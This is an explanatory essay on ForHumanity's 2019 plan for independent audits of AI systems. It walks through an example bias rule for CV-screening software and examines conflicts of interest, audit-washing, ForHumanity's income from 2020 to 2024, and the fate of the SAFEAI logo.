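Carrier published his full plan on the website of Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, on 12 February 2019. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) dates the organisation's first writing on independent audit to 2017. If that is right, ForHumanity chose auditing at least a year before the article appeared. The date is a recollection from six years later, but no other source is as specific.

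Much of the article is in the future tense. Carrier wrote about a "ForHumanity team" with dedicated staff, but he later said that ForHumanity was still one person in March 2020.

### From discussion to logo

Carrier divided the work into five audit silos: ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity. A staff member would head each silo and hold public office hours for two hours every day, at times chosen to suit working days around the world. People who missed them could catch up in a permanent online chat. When Carrier spoke to Brunner in about 2020, he called the heads "curators" and said he would judge them partly on how diverse a group they brought in.

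The head would look for a practice that most people in the discussion supported and turn it into a binary rule, one that a company either complies with or doesn't. ForHumanity later explained that the rules are binary because auditors are liable for their verdicts, and will fail a company to be safe if a rule is vague. For the same reason, no company can be certified as partly compliant.

The wider community would then consent to the rule or dissent from it. The head would record any dissent and try to reduce it by rewording the rule or working through cases. Once the head thought there was a consensus, the rule would go to ForHumanity's board with the arguments on both sides. The board would vote on the current set of rules every quarter.

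Carrier promised people without technical knowledge that their votes would "count just as much as everyone else's". But he didn't say how large a majority counted as a consensus, and the community voted before the head made a judgement and the board voted, so the process was closer to a very open consultation than to a democracy.

An outside audit firm would check companies against the approved rules, which anyone could read in advance. A company that fell short would get time to fix the problems. Under ForHumanity's scheme, a company that didn't would receive a public "failure", with details of what was wrong. A company that passed could pay to use the SAFEAI logo, including on its packaging. Carrier hoped shoppers would come to look for the logo.

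### An illustration: "the system should be fair"

Suppose a company sells software for ranking CVs, and someone comes to the bias silo's office hours and says that such software should be fair. Nobody could audit that requirement, because auditors could disagree about what "fair" means. One might think it means that the software ignores an applicant's sex, and another that it shortlists women and men at similar rates, so they could reach opposite verdicts on the same product.

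The silo head asks what evidence would settle the matter. After some weeks of discussion, she proposes a rule that lets an auditor answer yes or no. Once a year, the company must run the software on 1,000 past applications, and the shortlisting rate for either sex must be at least 80% of the rate for the other. The 80% comes from the four-fifths rule.

Most of the community consents, but three people object. A statistician says that a company at 79% would fail and one at 81% would pass, although the difference could easily be due to chance. An employer says that the men and women who apply may not be equally qualified. A campaigner asks why the rule doesn't cover disability. The head starts work on a separate disability rule and records the other two objections as dissent. At the end of the quarter the board reads the arguments and approves the rule.

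An audit firm then tests the software. Of the 1,000 applications, 600 came from men and 400 from women. The software shortlists 150 men (25%) and 72 women (18%). Since 18 is only 72% of 25, the company doesn't comply. The company uses the time it has been given to look for the cause, and finds that the software marks people down for gaps in employment, which more of the women have. After the company fixes this, the software shortlists 144 men (24%) and 84 women (21%). The ratio is now 87.5%, and the company passes. If it passes every other rule too, it can license the logo. If it had refused to fix the software, the public would have learned which rule it had failed.

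The rule helped here, because the company might never have looked for the fault otherwise. But if 100 of the 400 women are over 50, the software could still reach 84 by shortlisting 81 of the 300 younger women (27%) and only 3 of the 100 older ones (3%). Software that picked names at random would probably pass as well, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best applicants.

More rules could close both gaps, which helps to explain why ForHumanity ended up with so many. It had drafted more than 3,000 lines of audit rules by the time of its GoFundMe appeal, and Carrier told AI Data & Analytics Network in about 2024 that it had over 7,000 risk controls. ForHumanity's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT) Use Case Definitions* (2026) sorts the tools into 14 groups, from job seeking to dismissal, each with its own criteria. It also lists inaccurate systems as a risk separate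 from bias, so the random shortlist would presumably fail for inaccuracy.

Someone also has to decide which groups to compare. Carrier told Brunner that he wanted "a single set of global rules", but by 2023 ForHumanity was leaving this choice to local law. According to its manual, ForHumanity supports gender equality but will write rules without it for a country that does not hold that principle. In such a country, the rule in the example might not exist. This position is consistent for an organisation that wants governments to adopt its rules, but it means the same logo could stand for quite different things in two countries.

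### Grey areas

Carrier expected to find many questions without a yes or no answer. He would first break these into smaller yes-or-no questions, as the silo head did with fairness. Where that failed, he would require disclosure, because an auditor can always check whether a company has published something. If disclosure was also impossible, he would leave the subject out of the audit.

If the community could not agree on 80% or any other figure, the rule might only require the company to publish its shortlisting rates for women and men. The original software, with rates of 18% and 25%, would then pass once the company published them. Carrier argued that the public could at least "choose which shade of gray they prefer".

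People can do that when they choose a product for themselves, but a job applicant doesn't choose the employer's software. Disclosure could still help her indirectly, because journalists and regulators would read the figures even if she didn't, and a company might fix an embarrassing number before publishing it.

However, the logo is there so that people don't have to study the details, and it would look the same whether the company had published a ratio of 72% or 100%. Buyers could therefore learn less from the logo alone as ForHumanity settled more questions by disclosure.

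ForHumanity later built a similar approach into the wording of its rules. A company has to meet any rule that contains "shall". If a rule contains "should", the company can decline to follow it, provided it records why it considers the risk tolerable. If a rule contains "may", the company can choose freely but has to record its reasons. The auditor still answers yes or no in each case, but the answer for a "should" rule can be yes because the company has explained why it isn't following the recommendation.

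A record kept for an auditor is also a weaker form of disclosure than Carrier described in 2019, when he wanted the public to be able to choose. *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, which Carrier co-wrote with Falco, Shneiderman and others, says the audit should protect companies' intellectual property from "excess transparency". Companies would be unlikely to agree to an audit without some such protection, but it limits how much the public can judge for itself.

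### The conflict of interest in the licence fee

Carrier contrasted his plan with credit rating agencies, which charge the borrowers whose debt they rate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed, and critics partly blamed the way the agencies were paid. Carrier wrote that ForHumanity "does not exist to profit from audit compliance". Its income would come from donations and from licence fees paid by companies that had passed the audit.

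But those fees also create a conflict of interest, because ForHumanity would earn nothing from a failed audit. Carrier gave no price, so suppose a licence costs $10,000 and every company that passes buys one. If 80 out of 100 companies pass, ForHumanity receives $800,000. If 40 pass, it receives $400,000 for the same work on the rules. A rating agency can at least charge as much for a bad rating as for a good one, and its main temptation to be lenient is the fear of losing the client to a rival.

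As a safeguard, he planned for ForHumanity to write the rules but leave the audits to others, so it couldn't pass a particular company to collect the fee. It could still raise the overall pass rate by writing easier rules. If the board in the example had set the minimum at 70% instead of 80%, the CV software would have passed at the first attempt.

Open discussion and recorded dissent would make such a change hard to hide. ForHumanity would also have a reason to stay strict, because nobody would pay for a logo the public had stopped trusting. But the public might not learn that the rules were too weak until a certified product had hurt people.

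The separation also leaves the auditor with the rating agencies' problem. Carrier's article doesn't cover who would pay the audit firm. ForHumanity's 2023 manual lets an auditor accept reasonable audit fees from the company being audited, but no other income from it. An auditor who fails a client may therefore lose next year's fee.

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in fields including finance, health and the environment. They warned that companies can compromise auditors by selecting, paying or employing them, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make companies accountable for their algorithms. An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, shows how much auditors' dependence on companies can matter. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported pollution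 just under the legal limit when the true level was above it. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

ForHumanity adopted some protections, but the company still chooses its auditor. Under the 2023 manual, a firm can't advise and audit the same client within 12 months, and advisers and auditors can't keep sending each other clients. Auditors have to pass exams, and ForHumanity can inspect their working papers, which is a little like the checks in Gujarat.

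Weak audits can be worse than none if people rely on them. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for audits that give false assurance about bad practices. One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google had to obtain under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance for a period when Google lost several court rulings over its services. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, so Carrier's insistence on outside rules would have dealt with part of the problem.

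Facebook's civil rights audit had a different problem, in that nothing obliged the company to act on it. The auditors published a very critical report in 2020, but Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company would not make every change they wanted. Under Carrier's plan, a company that failed would get bad publicity and no logo, but Facebook had already had bad publicity and presumably didn't need a logo.

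Public failure is also difficult in a voluntary scheme because a company that expects to fail won't apply. If it wants the logo, it can first pay a consultant for a private rehearsal, which Carrier provided for in his May 2021 guide. The rehearsal may well lead to real improvements, but the public would then see almost only passes and couldn't tell whether the companies were good or the rules were easy. Carrier also retreated from the promise of public failure in the guide, which left local rules to decide what had to be disclosed and said a company's dealings with its auditor could sometimes stay confidential.

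ForHumanity has since improved the financial arrangement. By 2023 it was licensing its rules to auditors, consultants, software makers and teachers, who owed it fees when they earned revenue from the rules. If auditors earn the same for a failed audit as for a passed one, ForHumanity no longer loses money when companies fail. It still gains from more audits, and easy rules would lead more companies to volunteer. But long and difficult rules increase sales of training and advice.

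Approval by a regulator is a better safeguard than any of these. According to the manual, once a government or regulator has approved a set of rules, it alone decides on changes, so ForHumanity could not quietly relax them to bring in more business. Companies can also look for the easiest standard if no law names one, and Kahn reports that AVERI is working on auditing standards too.

### What followed

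ForHumanity never came close to the income the plan required. Its GoFundMe appeal had raised $1,651 of its $10,000 goal from 25 donations. The appeal mentions over 100 contributors, which dates it to between March 2020 and May 2021, by which time Carrier counted over 300.

The income figures below come from the 2024 tax return that Siviq reproduces. PlainCharity confirms the 2024 figure to the nearest thousand dollars. The numbers of people come from the organisation itself.

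| Year | Members or contributors | Income |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 (March) | $1,300 |
| 2021 | over 300 (May) | $30,450 |
| 2022 | – | $36,043 |
| 2023 | over 1,500 (August) | $95,124 |
| 2024 | over 2,200 | $29,137 |

The peak in 2023 came from $70,000 in contributions. In 2024 ForHumanity received $12,000 in contributions and $17,137 for its services, which could include licences, courses and exams. It spent $63,369, including $40,000 to Carrier for working 60 hours a week, and ended the year with $2,718. Its total income from 2020 to 2024 was about $192,000, less than the $200,000 needed to pay five silo heads for one year at Carrier's rate.

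Volunteers did the work instead. In a September 2021 letter, Carrier and colleagues described ForHumanity as "unfunded", and under its code of conduct contributors donate their time and the rights to what they write. By January 2026 ForHumanity counted over 3,100 of them. These counts are rough, since anyone may join, and the letter gives 400, 450 and 500 in different places. With these volunteers, Carrier produced thousands of lines of rules, more than his finances would suggest.

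Carrier had much less success with the logo. He did not use the name SAFEAI in his interview with Brunner, and the undated licence terms in ForHumanity's *Authored work acceptable use standards* refer only to IAAIS, the initials of Independent Audit of AI Systems. The new logo has to go on the front of a product's package, smaller than the product's name. Auditors, consultants and ForHumanity's members can also use it, as long as they make clear in what capacity they are doing so. A shopper would therefore have to read the small print to know whether anyone had audited the product.

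There is no public record of a company certified under SAFEAI or its later name. At the time of the GoFundMe appeal, ForHumanity was only "beginning to see audits performed in a test environment". Carrier said in about 2024 that numerous groups were licensing its work to build products or become compliant, which is not the same as passing an audit. The certificates ForHumanity advertises on its website are for people who pass its exams. A company could have passed an audit without announcing it, but that seems unlikely, because the main commercial reason to pass was to advertise it.
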